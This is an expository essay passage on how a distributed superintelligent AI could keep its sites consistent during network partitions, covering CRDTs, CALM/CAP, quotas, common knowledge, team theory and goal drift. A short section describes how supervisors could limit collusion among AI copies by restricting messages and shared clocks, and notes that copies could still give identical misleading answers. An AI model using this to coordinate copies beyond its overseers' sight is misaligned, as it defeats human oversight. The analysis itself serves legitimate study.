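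$$x \sqcup y = y \sqcup x, \qquad (x \sqcup y) \sqcup z = x \sqcup (y \sqcup z), \qquad x \sqcup x = x$$

Mathematicians call these properties *commutativity*, *associativity* and *idempotence*. Together they mean that the result does not depend on the order in which records arrive, how sites group them, or whether any are repeated.

For example, to track the fuel reserve, each site keeps a row of seven numbers showing the total each site has released so far, and it may change only its own number. During the partition, A releases 70 units, so its group has (70,0,0,0,0,0,0). E releases 60, so its group has (0,0,0,0,60,0,0). After the repair, sites merge their rows by taking the larger number in each position. Every site then has (70,0,0,0,60,0,0), a total of 130 units released.

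Sites often resend messages after a break, because they can't tell which ones arrived. If E's row arrives twice, the larger number in its position is still 60. A rule that added the totals would count E's release twice and get 190. Taking the larger number is safe because a site's total never falls. To record deliveries to the reserve, the AI would keep a second row and subtract one total from the other.

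This is better than the 40 units that every site would have recorded under Gilbert and Lynch's central-site method. The merged record correctly shows that the sites have promised 30 more units than exist, but the shortage remains.

Removing items takes more care. Suppose the AI keeps a list of bridges that are safe for heavy vehicles. If it merged the two groups' lists, a bridge that A had removed would reappear from E's copy. A standard solution is to keep one set of bridges ever approved and another of bridges ever condemned, and to merge each set separately. The AI treats a bridge as safe if it is in the first set and not in the second. The designer still has to decide what happens if one group adds an item while the other removes it. Removal should probably take precedence for a list of safe bridges, and addition for a list of people who need rescuing.

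A correct merge also comes too late for anyone who has already acted on an outdated list. If A condemns a bridge during the partition, E still lists it as safe and may send a convoy across before the lists are merged.

### Conclusions that new information can't overturn

The CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity") identifies which conclusions a site can act on early. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, state it for computer programs. A program can run consistently without coordination exactly when it is *monotonic*, meaning that new information can add to its conclusions but never retract one. If *P*(*S*) is what the program concludes from a set of information *S*, then for any larger set *T*:

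$$S \subseteq T \implies P(S) \subseteq P(T)$$

Coordination here means waiting for other sites to confirm something, not just receiving their data. Hellerstein and Alvaro compare two jobs. In the first, a computer looks for deadlocks, in which two tasks are each waiting for the other to finish. It can report a deadlock as soon as it finds one, because information from other machines may reveal more deadlocks but can't rule this one out. In the second, a computer deletes stored objects that nothing refers to any more. It has to get a response from every machine before deleting an object, because any machine that hasn't responded may hold a reference to it.

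An AI could likewise report immediately that two ministries were each waiting for the other. But before closing a warehouse on the grounds that no region needed it, the AI would have to hear from every region, which it can't do during a partition.

The theorem began as a conjecture by Hellerstein in 2010, and other researchers first proved it for database queries. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) proves both directions for data copied across several sites. Hellerstein's 2026 version covers any task that a designer can describe by listing the acceptable outputs for each input, even if there are several. Such a task needs no coordination exactly when any outputs that different sites give can later grow into a single acceptable one. He also derives a general form of the CAP theorem, which says that sites on both sides of a partition can keep giving every permitted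 answer and remain consistent only if the task meets the same condition.

One of Hellerstein's examples is an election in which three voters choose between two candidates and can't change their votes. After two votes for the same candidate, anyone can announce the winner, because the third vote makes no difference. If the first two votes are split, an official can safely say that nobody has won *yet*. But announcing as a final result that nobody has won would mean closing the polls and shutting out the third voter. Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable choice a *commitment*, and in his account coordination exists to enforce commitments.

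#### How much of an AI's thinking is monotonic

A mathematical proof stays valid whatever else the AI learns, and a list of observations only grows, but new information can overturn most practical conclusions. E might judge that a storm will miss the coast, then change its mind when A's readings arrive. It might also treat a road as open because nobody has reported it closed. These conclusions are reasonable but not monotonic, and greater intelligence wouldn't change that.

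The AI could still restore agreement between its sites' beliefs fairly easily. If each site keeps the evidence behind its conclusions in a form it can share, the sites can merge their evidence after the repair and work out the conclusions again. They will reach the same conclusions if they start with the same prior beliefs and use the same fixed method. This is an inference from the CALM theorem. Merging the evidence would not undo anything the sites had already done based on their earlier conclusions.

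Good design can reduce the coordination a task needs. In Dynamo, additions to a shopping cart merge easily, but checkout doesn't, because a server might process it before some of the customer's changes have arrived. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a checkout request that carries a list of all the changes that preceded it, so each server waits until it has processed those changes. An AI's order to start building could similarly list the surveys it depends on. A site would then wait for those surveys but not for confirmation from every other site.

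Hellerstein also notes that a commitment needs no coordination if only one site may ever make it. The AI could put F in charge of the coastal plan, and F could then decide alone during any partition. The other sites still couldn't start building until they heard from F, and they might wait forever if F were destroyed.

### Two valid choices that break a rule

If each group approves a request for 60 of the 100 units during the partition, each approval is valid on its own, but together they exceed the limit. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (2014) calls a set of operations *invariant confluent* when records that each obey a rule always obey it after merging. In its example of a payroll database, two sites can separately remove users without breaking a rule that every user has a unique number. But if the rule is that the database always has at least one user, two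 sites could each remove a different one of the last two users, leaving none.

A simple way to enforce a limit on a total is to divide the total in advance. The AI can't know where its network will break, so it would have to give a quota to each site rather than to each side of a partition. Of the 100 units, each of the seven sites could release 14 without asking, which leaves two unassigned. In the four-three split, the larger group could release up to 56 units and the smaller group up to 42. Together they could never exceed 100, and neither would need to know anything about the other.

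But neither group could now meet a request for 60 in full. If only the group of three received such a request, it would have to refuse 18 units while the other group's share went unused. Quotas therefore prevent overspending but sometimes force a group to refuse requests that the combined quotas would have covered. A superintelligence could reduce this loss by forecasting demand well and moving quotas between sites while its links worked. The loss is also smaller when a region can use a partial delivery.

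The same method works for money, and in some cases for water. If the gates of the two spillways above the town can open partway, each site could have permission to open its gates halfway, and the town would stay dry even if both sites acted at once. Quotas can also prevent clashes over names. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two AI coding agents that each created a database change numbered 267, and the second change silently overwrote the first. Giving each agent its own block of numbers would have prevented this.

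#### A budget of twenty commands

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested quotas and some alternatives on teams of AI agents. Each team had a planner, an executor that ran commands and a verifier that checked the work, all using the model GPT-6 Sol. Each team could run 20 commands in total. Heng ran each arrangement five times.

| Arrangement | Runs over budget |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
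| Team that could see the running count | 4 of 5 |
| Program that refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 |

The ordinary teams ran between 57 and 72 commands. Showing them the count lowered the median from 70 to 29 but seldom kept them within the limit. The quotas didn't seem to hurt the work. Teams with quotas passed all the task's checks in four runs out of five, compared with two out of five when a program enforced the shared limit, though Heng graded the two arrangements slightly differently.

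The experiment was small, with five runs of one model, and it didn't involve a partition. A superintelligence that could see the count could presumably stop at 20. The experiment is more useful for comparing the two methods that worked. A program that counts every command must receive a record of each one, so during a partition every request from the side it couldn't reach would have to be refused, while quotas would keep working on both sides.

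A limit also has to apply to the right quantity. In an earlier round, Heng's program counted something other than the commands that affected the grade, and the count made no difference to the results. A quota on the fuel that sites release would likewise do nothing about a leak.

### Acts that have no merge

Hellerstein's definition of consistency is strict partly because a system can't take back an output once someone has acted on it. The AI can correct its fuel record, but it can't recover fuel that a region has burned. If both groups fire a missile at the same target, they can't recover the second one, whatever rule they use to merge their logs.

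Many acts are harder to undo than a database entry but less final than a missile launch. An airline that sells one seat twice can compensate a passenger, so the harm is limited. A fuel shipment can turn back until it reaches its destination. During a partition, an availability-first AI could therefore start with the steps that are easy to reverse and put off the others for as long as possible. E could load 60 units onto a train before it knew whether they were available, and hold the train at the last junction. On the coast, both groups could build whatever foundations the two plans share. This borrows the tentative write from Bayou, but Bayou could undo a write using almost no resources, whereas moving a train back and forth uses fuel.

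After the repair, the AI also has to find every plan that rests on outdated information. Heng tested this problem with an AI assistant for a simulated phone company. The assistant read a customer's details, and one of them changed before it acted. Ordinary checks asked only whether an action met the company's current rules, and they let the assistant act on the old figure in all ten trials. A program that recorded everything the assistant had read, and checked whether any of it had changed, prevented this every time. An AI's sites would need a similar record of what each pending decision depended on. If they merged only their facts, E would learn that A had condemned a bridge, but not that next month's deliveries depended on it.

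### What can go on and what has to wait

An AI's activities during a partition can be sorted by these tests:

| Activity | During the partition | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting observations, proving theorems, logging actions | Both groups carry on | Sites merge their records |
| Spending fuel, money or other divisible resources | Each group stays within its quotas | Sites add up the spending and set new quotas |
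| Numbering permits or naming new projects | Each site uses its own block | Nothing to repair |
| Choosing one plan for a shared coastline | Sites wait, unless a majority or the site in charge can decide | The sites left out adopt the decision |
| Hard-to-reverse acts that the other group may have ruled out | Sites wait | Sites check for conflicts before they act |

This sorting is an inference from the theorems, not a published classification. It applies to steps more than to whole projects, because one project can include every kind of step. On the coast, both sides can keep surveying and can use concrete within a quota, but the choice of plan has to wait.

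When a choice in the last two rows has a deadline, the AI may have to risk incompatible acts. It would do better to take that risk only for those choices than to put availability first for every choice.

### Teams that divide their own work

In experiments, teams of AI agents quickly ran into conflicts when nobody had settled in advance who would do what. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared teams that were given fixed programming subtasks with teams that chose their own. The self-organizing teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the preassigned teams. Agents in the self-organizing teams edited the same file at the same time, replaced each other's finished work, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were complete.

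The self-organizing teams were also slower, with a median speed 0.88 times that of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for preassigned teams. But they coped better with slow members, because faster agents could pick up unfinished work. The slowest agent typically kept the others waiting 1.42 seconds per round in self-organizing teams and 2.64 seconds in preassigned teams.

These agents could message each other throughout, so a partition would probably have hurt the self-organizing teams more than the preassigned ones. A superintelligence would coordinate far better than the models in this test while its links worked. During a partition, though, assigning work early should still help, because an agent needs no messages to follow an assignment it already has. The drawback should also remain, since A can't take over F's unfinished work without finding out how far F has got.

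Merging the work afterwards may be harder for AI agents than for databases. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* that agents store evidence, plans and tool-use records, and that conflicts between these are often about meaning and depend on the state of the world. They note that nobody has yet formally defined consistency for memory shared by several agents. Meiklejohn, who spent years working on CRDTs, considers it an open question how many of the database techniques will carry over. For example, two sites could automatically merge their lists of evidence about a minister, but if A has promoted the minister while E has opened a corruption inquiry, no general rule can combine the two actions.

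### Merging copies of a model

Sites can merge evidence and recalculate their beliefs only if they have kept the evidence. Today's AI models store most of what they learn in their *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds, and training adjusts all of these at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, shows that several copies of a model can train separately and still merge their weights.

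In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips work in step and share one up-to-date set of weights, so a single failure can hold up the whole run. The Google team compares this to the CAP theorem, using consistency to mean that every chip has the same weights and availability to mean that training continues when hardware fails. They argue that training should put availability first. The comparison is an analogy, since the theorem is about answers to requests, not progress in training.

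The method divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model on different data without waiting for the rest. A central program regularly collects part of the weights from the learners that are ready, as long as there are enough of them. It calculates how much each learner's weights have changed since the last shared version and averages these changes, giving more influence to learners that have processed more data. It then updates the shared version and sends it to the learners, which overwrite that part of their own copies with it.

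In a simulated system of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a chip failed roughly every 13 seconds. With 16 learners, the system spent 86% of its time on useful work. With a single learner that could drop broken chips and continue, it spent 40%, because the learner needed tens of seconds to reorganize after each failure. With a single learner that couldn't do this, it spent 18%. In training experiments on far fewer real chips, the resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

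This is encouraging evidence that parts of a superintelligence can learn separately for a while and then pool what they have learned. But in the simulated failures, chips stopped working. A group of sites that kept learning alone for a week might drift much further from the others, and the average of two very different sets of weights may be worse than either.

Even if sites could merge their weights perfectly, they might not be able to reconcile their decisions. A point between two similar sets of weights is often a good model, but a wall built halfway between the locations chosen in two plans may protect nobody. All the learners were also reducing the same measure of error, so further training could correct a poor merge. Nobody outside the system had relied on a learner's weights before the central program overwrote them, so overwriting them could waste only computing time. If E has promised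 fuel to a region, overwriting E's weights doesn't cancel the promise. Even if the seven sites loaded identical weights as soon as the cable was repaired, they would still have to decide which region went short of fuel.

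## Acting in concert without exchanging messages

Two of the methods described so far need no messages at the moment of acting. Quotas let each site release fuel without contacting the others, and the rule "east, if in doubt" would have stopped the two dam sites from opening both spillways. Both methods work because the sites agree on them in advance, while they can still communicate. An AI with identical parts could take this much further by storing the same detailed plan at every site before any cable broke. Each site would then know what the plan required of the others, and they could act together without exchanging messages.

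The idea that the sites can act in concert without exchanging messages is probably the best reply to the worry that a partition would split the AI, and much of it holds up. But the sites still can't make a new joint commitment after the partition begins, even if some of their messages get through.

### Two generals and a messenger

The standard illustration is the *coordinated attack problem*, which the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978. Two divisions of an army camp on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet, and neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. Their only link is a messenger, who normally takes an hour to cross the valley but may get lost or captured. Both generals are loyal, whereas the Byzantine generals problem allows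 for traitors.

General A sends General B a proposal to attack at dawn, and the message arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgment. The acknowledgment arrives too, but B doesn't know that, and B knows that A won't attack without it. So A has to acknowledge the acknowledgment, and the same problem recurs.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no number of messages is enough for two generals to coordinate an attack when messages can be lost. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the number was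 the smallest. So the generals never attack, even if every message arrives.

What they lack is common knowledge. If neither ever attacks alone, then whenever they attack, each knows that both are attacking, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Writing $E\varphi$ for "everyone knows $\varphi$", common knowledge of $\varphi$ is the endless list

$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge EE\varphi \wedge EEE\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

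Each delivered message adds at most one level to the list.

Halpern and Moses prove a more general theorem about networks that may lose any message. In such a network, a fact is common knowledge at a given moment only if it would have been common knowledge even if no messages had arrived. If B received the last message to arrive, A can't tell whether it arrived, so A has the same information either way. A fact is common knowledge only if A knows that it is, so it must be common knowledge in both cases or in neither. We can remove every message in this way, one at a time, without changing what is common knowledge.

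Sites that cannot exchange messages still have two sources of common knowledge, which are whatever the designer put into every site before the system started and a shared clock. At five o'clock, it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. A stored plan needs only these two sources. The generals could have coordinated by agreeing, before they parted, to attack at dawn on Tuesday, but Gray's puzzle excludes this solution with the assumption that neither attacks if no message arrives.

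Changing a stored plan is much harder. Suppose the generals had agreed to attack at dawn on Tuesday, and on Monday night A learns that the enemy has reinforcements. Attacking together is now a bad idea, but attacking alone would be a disaster. A can send word that the attack is off, but B will attack if he hears nothing, and by the same argument no exchange of acknowledgments can assure both generals that they have agreed to cancel. If they must never act separately, A has to join an attack that he knows is a mistake.

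### Which tasks need common knowledge

Uncertain delivery times can prevent common knowledge even when no messages are lost. Suppose every message between sites A and E arrives either instantly or after 100 milliseconds, and A sends E an undated message. A can't be sure that E has it until 100 milliseconds have passed. E can't tell when A sent it, so E has to wait 100 milliseconds after receiving it to be sure that A is sure. Each further level takes another 100 milliseconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the sites never reach it. If the message carries the time it was sent and both sites read the same clock, its arrival becomes common knowledge 100 milliseconds after the stated time. But real clocks never agree perfectly, and Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no new fact ever becomes common knowledge in a practical system, or even among people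 in a room.

People make agreements anyway. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, explain that common knowledge is necessary only for acting at exactly the same instant, and that most tasks can make do with less:

| What the sites must guarantee | When messages can achieve it |
|---|---|
| They all act at the same instant | Messages arrive within a known time and the sites share a perfect clock |
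| They all act within a few seconds of each other | Messages arrive within a few seconds |
| If one acts, the others eventually do | Every message arrives eventually |
| If one acts, the others very probably do | Messages usually arrive |

If the network may lose any message, only the last of these is possible for a plan that the sites didn't make beforehand. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually follow. But they can make it likely. If A sends ten messengers, each with a one in ten chance of capture, and attacks at dawn regardless, A will attack alone once in ten billion times. As with the three cables, this assumes that the captures are independent.

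Few acts of government have to happen at one instant. Starting a sea wall at both ends on the same morning is convenient, but starting one end a day late does no great harm. Raft also solves an easier problem than the generals face. Once B has committed a coastal plan, no site will commit a different one in its place, but a site that stays cut off may never receive the plan. The coordinated attack problem therefore seriously limits surprise attacks and similar acts, but is only a minor limit on most of what a ruling AI does.

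### The best plan for a team that can't talk

Where the sites can tolerate some mismatch, a plan fixed in advance can be judged by how well it does on average. The economist Jacob Marschak founded team theory to study such problems, setting it out in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) and later developing it with Roy Radner. *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) gives the general form of the problem. Each member of a team will observe only some of the facts, and everyone knows the probabilities beforehand. The team chooses a rule for each member for turning observations into a decision, and it chooses all the rules together to make the expected result as good as possible.

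In a two-site version of Arrow's example, A has cement and E has steel. Each section of sea wall takes one ton of each and is worth 1. A ton kept for local repairs is worth 0.25, and a ton sent to the wall without a matching ton from the other site is wasted. Each site's stock is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 96 tons, and each site must load its train before it can hear from the other.

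| Plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| Both sites keep everything | 24 |
| Both send everything | 32 |
| Each sends what it has, up to 48 tons | 34 |
| The sites compare stocks, and both send the smaller amount | 40 |

Arrow proves that without messages the best rule in problems of this kind is always a ceiling, the same for every member. With these figures the ceiling is 48 tons. Raising it by a ton would add a section of wall only if both sites had more than 48 tons, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average gain is a quarter of a section. It would also take a ton, worth a quarter of a section, from each site that had more than 48 tons. On average one of the two sites does, so the average loss is also a quarter of a section.

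The last two rows differ by 6, which is the *value of communication*. An AI should be willing to give up as many as 6 points for a working link before the trains leave. The CAP theorem implies only that a partition can cause a loss, whereas team theory gives the size of that loss. Here it is modest, since the silent plan gains 10 of the 16 points that full communication would gain over keeping everything at home.

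The value of communication also depends on how much leftover cement and steel are worth. If they were worthless, both sites would send everything, and messages would add nothing. If each leftover ton were worth half a section of wall or more, the sites would do best to build no wall, and messages would again add nothing. Messages are most valuable between these extremes, where the right decision at one site depends on what the other has.

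### Planning for a long silence

One shipment needs one simple rule per site, but in a long partition each site observes and acts many times, and its actions may change what the others see later. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines a general version of this problem, the *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or DEC-POMDP. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and chooses an action. The combined actions determine the agents' shared reward and the probability of each possible next state of the world. A plan gives each agent an action for every sequence of observations it might have received. The task is to find a plan whose expected total reward over a fixed number of steps is high enough.

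Bernstein and colleagues prove that with two or more agents this problem is NEXP-complete. Roughly, it is as hard as any problem for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No method can solve every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and this doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. The worst-case time probably grows doubly exponentially, whereas known methods for a single agent with incomplete information take exponential time.

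Their proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Coin tosses pick two squares on a huge grid, one for each of two agents. Each agent sees only its own square and names a type of tile to put there. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, or if their squares are neighbors and the rules forbid placing those tiles side by side. They can be sure of losing no points only if they have agreed beforehand on a tiling of the whole grid that follows these rules. Forty tosses are enough to pick both squares on a grid of about a million squares, and eighty are enough for a grid of about a trillion. A stored plan for a divided AI likewise has to fit together for every pair of situations that two sites might face.

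Communication improves a team's best plan and makes that plan easier to find. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) shows that if sending messages carries no penalty, finding the best plan is no harder for a team than for a single agent. So a partition makes planning harder, at least in the worst case.

The AI has some control over how hard this problem is. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem drops to NP-complete if no agent's actions affect another's part of the world and the agents' observations together reveal everything relevant. That is still hard, but much less so. An AI could therefore divide its territory so that its sites interfere with each other as little as possible. For example, planning for a river is easier if one site controls both spillways than if two sites control one each.

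Nobody knows at the start how long a partition will last, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the problem is undecidable when there is no fixed end, so no algorithm can solve every case. This is true even for a single agent, so the partition doesn't cause the undecidability. All of these results concern exact solutions to the worst cases, but a superintelligence needs only good plans, and it can look for them while its links still work.

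### Situations that look the same

Even the best plan can't give a site a safe action where none exists. Heng, whose experiment with a budget of twenty commands showed quotas at work, proves exactly when one does. Let $\Omega(x)$ be what a site observes when the world is in state $x$, and let $C(x)$ be the actions that are valid in that state. A rule that always picks a valid action exists exactly when, for every observation $y$,

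$$\bigcap_{x\,:\,\Omega(x)=y} C(x) \neq \emptyset$$

For a site to always act validly, all the situations that look the same to it must share at least one valid action. This condition is necessary because the site does the same thing in all of those situations, and sufficient because the site can choose an action they share.

Suppose the AI was considering three coastal plans when the network failed, and the group of four may since have adopted any of them. E has the same information in all three cases, but each plan requires E to build something different. However E decides, its chances of choosing the three plans add up to at most one, so in at least one case its chance of being right is a third or less. With *k* such cases, no method can guarantee a better chance than 1/*k*. E, F and G can't improve on this by debating among themselves, because once they have pooled their observations,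 they learn nothing more about the group of four from further discussion.

A very small message could help a great deal. With eight possible plans, one bit raises the best guaranteed chance that sites choose the same plan from one in eight to one in four, and three bits make it certain. An AI would therefore have good reason to keep a radio link at every site, even one too slow to carry anything more.

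The bound limits only what a site can guarantee, so a site that can predict the others may do much better on average. If E knows A's way of thinking well enough to be 95% sure which plan the others adopted, it can build to that plan and be right 95% of the time. But an adversary would try to bring about the cases where E is wrong.

#### The hidden event

Heng tested the theorem on GPT-6 Sol with 40 puzzles. In each one, the model read a log of 60 events in which three teams changed a shared setting, undid changes and restored them. The model then had to name the current version. It solved all 40 puzzles when it could see the whole log. Heng then hid the last event, which could have been any of three operations, each leading to a different answer.

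| What the model had | Correct answers with the last event hidden |
|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A second role to check the answer | 13 of 40 |
| A majority vote over five attempts | 13 of 39 |
| A tool that couldn't reveal the event | 13 of 40 |
| A tool that could reveal it | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence stating the current version | 40 of 40 |

None of the first four methods did significantly better than chance, which was one in three. Heng designed the puzzles so that the log didn't determine the answer, and the scores mostly confirm that the design worked. More interestingly, GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence fell from 100% to between 35% and 45% on these puzzles, which is close to the odds of guessing correctly.

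A weaker model did worse. In a follow-up with 80 new puzzles, Claude Haiku 5.5 got at most 6 right without the missing fact. In 76 of the 80, it named the version in force before the hidden event. A site would make the same mistake if it assumed that the last plan it had heard of was still in force.

A prior agreement can make that assumption true. If the AI has a rule that nobody may change the coastal plan during a partition, E knows which plan the others are following. But the rule works by preventing the group of four from responding to anything it learns. If the rule instead lets that group switch plans when a survey finds soft ground, E still knows the rule but has to guess what the survey found. Agreeing in advance can remove E's uncertainty about how the others will choose, but not about what they have seen. The AI therefore has to choose, for each kind of decision, how much to limit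 its sites' responses to new information in order to keep them acting together.

### Copies that simulate one another

Some people have hoped to get around this by having separated parties carry simulations of each other. One version, sometimes called *far coordination*, is meant for civilizations spread over many stars. Before a colony ship leaves, the colonists and the people who stay behind exchange copies of their main decision-makers. Later, when messages would take too long, each side asks the copies it received what the other side would do. The method relies on a calculation giving the same result wherever it runs.

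If an AI's sites are identical, each already has most of what it needs to predict the others. Site E can predict what site A would do in a situation by working out what it would do itself in A's place. Separate simulations of each site would be useful only if the sites had different skills or programs.

Whether E uses a simulation or its own judgment, it can reproduce A's way of thinking but lacks A's evidence. A simulated A will give the right answer only if E tells it what the real A has seen. E can run the simulation on many possible sets of observations and weight the results by their probabilities, which is a good way to estimate a figure like 95%. But every yes-or-no event that A may have seen and E has not doubles the number of possible histories. After 10 such events there are about a thousand, and after 40 about a trillion. Many of these histories would lead A to the same action,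 which makes the problem smaller, but it still grows for as long as the partition lasts.

Even perfect simulations never finish if site A decides by simulating site E and E decides by simulating A, because each simulation contains another. The sites can avoid this if each works out the best joint plan and then carries out its own part, as in team theory.

The other problem is that identical copies with identical information do identical things, even when they need to do different things. They need some difference between them, such as their names, and a rule that uses it, like "east, if in doubt" at the dam.

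#### What copies can't do without a clock

The same limits are useful to supervisors who worry that copies of an AI might conspire against them. Restricting communication prevents any coordination that depends on new shared knowledge. Without a shared clock, the copies can't act simultaneously or in a planned sequence. Neither measure stops copies from giving the same misleading answer to the same question, because that requires no coordination.

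These measures target the sources of common knowledge that Halpern and Moses identified. An enemy of a ruling AI could use them too. If the enemy cut the cables and also interfered with the sites' clocks, a stored plan to act at noon on Tuesday would no longer bring the sites together. Each site would need an accurate clock that didn't depend on outside signals. The clocks needn't be perfect. If they never differ by more than a second, the sites can still act within a second of each other.

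### How separate experience wears the method down

All of this works best just after the break, when the sites are still nearly identical, because from then on they learn different things. A week later, A may have found that its flood forecasts were too optimistic and corrected them. E's model of A's reasoning would then be out of date, and E would predict decisions that A no longer makes. Small errors in the model also add up if E relies on it for many decisions in a row. E may also keep coordinating with A after A has been destroyed.

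Regular contact would repair most of this drift, since the sites could exchange fresh copies whenever a link came back. But they would still drift between contacts, and during a partition they may have no contact at all.

The other remedy is to freeze whatever the sites use to predict each other. Each site could keep an unchanged copy of the program they all had at their last contact, and use that copy for joint decisions. If the sites gave it only the information they had all shared by then and the time, it would produce the same answer everywhere without any exchange of messages, however much the sites had learned since.

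Joint decisions made this way cannot reflect anything that has happened since the break. This hardly matters after an hour, but after a year the frozen program might still be sending fuel to a town that had moved away from the coast. Freezing everything the sites know how to do would make them still more predictable and even less able to cope with anything new.

An AI could limit the damage by using the frozen program only where a mismatch would be worse than an outdated decision, as with two halves of a sea wall. Each site would use its latest knowledge for everything else. The program could also have an expiry date, known to all the sites in advance, after which each would act on its own judgment. The sites would then at least know when to stop relying on one another. But a site has to keep following the old program even after learning that a different action would be better, and it might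 stop if what it learned also changed its goals.

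## What happens when the goals themselves can change

Each site of the AI can keep its own copy of the AI's goals, but this fully protects the goals from a partition only if nobody can revise them. A goal that can change is shared data, like the fuel record, so an isolated site may keep pursuing a goal that the other sites have already replaced.

### Goals that nothing can rewrite

The proof of the CAP theorem depends on a write that one side of the partition doesn't see. If a goal never changes, there can be no such write to it, so E can consult its own copy immediately and always be right, however long the partition lasts.

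The copies could still decay. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values for millions of years without losing any information. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the majority value for each bit. If each of seven copies independently has a one in a thousand chance of getting a particular bit wrong, the majority will be wrong about once in 29 billion cases. The same method protects calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

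A site can hold enough copies to correct its own errors, even during a partition. Copies at other sites matter only when a disaster destroys a whole site, and the AI can then replace what it lost.

Finnveden and his colleagues describe how an AI could preserve a goal by storing a digital mind that has studied it in detail. The AI could restart this mind from the stored copy whenever a new dilemma arises and ask it for a judgment. A text records too little for this purpose. We can't, for example, find out what the Bible's writers would have thought of a new technology. Finnveden and his colleagues consider the case for exact storage solid. They are less certain that the systems acting on the stored values would stay faithful to them, though they think an institution that wanted to could probably eliminate nearly all drift from internal causes.

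### The same words, applied differently

Error correction keeps the stored goal the same and makes programs run as written, but a program that is running correctly can still learn something that changes how it applies the goal. Finnveden and colleagues raise this problem themselves. An AI has to keep learning to act well, and if its goals are bound up with its other habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning may shift them. Goals also refer to concepts, whose meanings can change.

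Suppose the goal is to keep every coastal town safe from floods. During a long partition, the group of four deals with several houseboat settlements and comes to treat them as towns. The group of three deals only with camps of seasonal workers, and comes to count a place as a town only if it stands on land and people live there all year. A storm then threatens a houseboat settlement between the two regions. The group of four would protect it and the group of three wouldn't, although their copies of the goal are identical.

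This could be a difference in belief or in goal. To find out which, the sites can merge their evidence after the repair. If they then agree on what a town is, only their beliefs had diverged. If they have all seen the same cases and still disagree, their goals have diverged, even though the text of those goals hasn't changed. Finnveden and his colleagues list a similar sign of drift, which is that an AI's judgment depends on the order in which it heard the arguments.

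The main remedy that Finnveden and his colleagues propose is to consult the original judge, which the AI has stored. For an important decision, the AI would start several fresh copies of the judge, give each a different summary of the situation, and let them discuss it. E could do this on its own, but the other group could consult its own copies about a different set of cases and get a different ruling. The researchers therefore prefer a central source of interpretation, as far as the speed of light allows, because parts that maintain their own values might acquire slightly different ones and come into conflict.

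During a partition, E can't reach the center. A ruling that binds every site is also a write, so having to interpret the goal brings back the problem that fixing it was supposed to solve. When a case is too unclear to judge, Finnveden and his colleagues suggest choosing an option that is less than ideal but definitely not catastrophic. For E, that might mean protecting the houseboats whenever it has pumps to spare. They also describe a much more drastic option, in which the institution halts all technological and social change to prevent unforeseen dilemmas.

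### Whether a ruling AI could trust its own parts

Economists call it a *principal-agent problem* when someone delegates a task and the delegate has different aims. Some people think a singleton would always have this problem, because each of its distant parts would pursue some smaller goal on its behalf. Strict control would make those parts worse at their jobs, just as army units waiting for orders usually fight less well than units that can decide in the field. But parts with more freedom might act against the goals of the whole.

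Others reply that people have this problem because evolution made each of us selfish, and an AI's parts needn't be. Ants in a colony seem largely free of it. Doubters point to cancer and autoimmune disease, in which parts of one body turn against the rest. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because copying errors help a species adapt when its surroundings change, while engineers already copy vital software so reliably that they never expect to see an error.

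An AI could go further and put each site's instructions in read-only memory. The doubters argue that this would prevent drift only if the site also retained nothing it learned. It would have to erase the rest of its memory regularly and destroy itself if its backup copies of the instructions failed. Such a site couldn't adapt to anything its designers had not foreseen. The AI might still accept this if it expected losing control to be worse.

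The doubters' design is more extreme than necessary if an AI can separate its goals from its beliefs, because the goals could then stay in read-only memory while everything else changed. Finnveden and his colleagues think this may be possible, for instance with an explicit formula for scoring outcomes. But the formula would still refer to things like towns, and each site would have to learn what those are. The researchers also describe a compromise, in which the AI frequently resets the systems whose tasks need little background and has them supervise the ones whose tasks need long experience. Nobody knows how fully a superintelligence's goals could be separated from the rest of its thinking.

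### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have tested whether language models keep following a written goal that stays in their instructions throughout a task. Because the text can't change during these tests, they show whether an intact copy of the goal is enough to keep a model following it.

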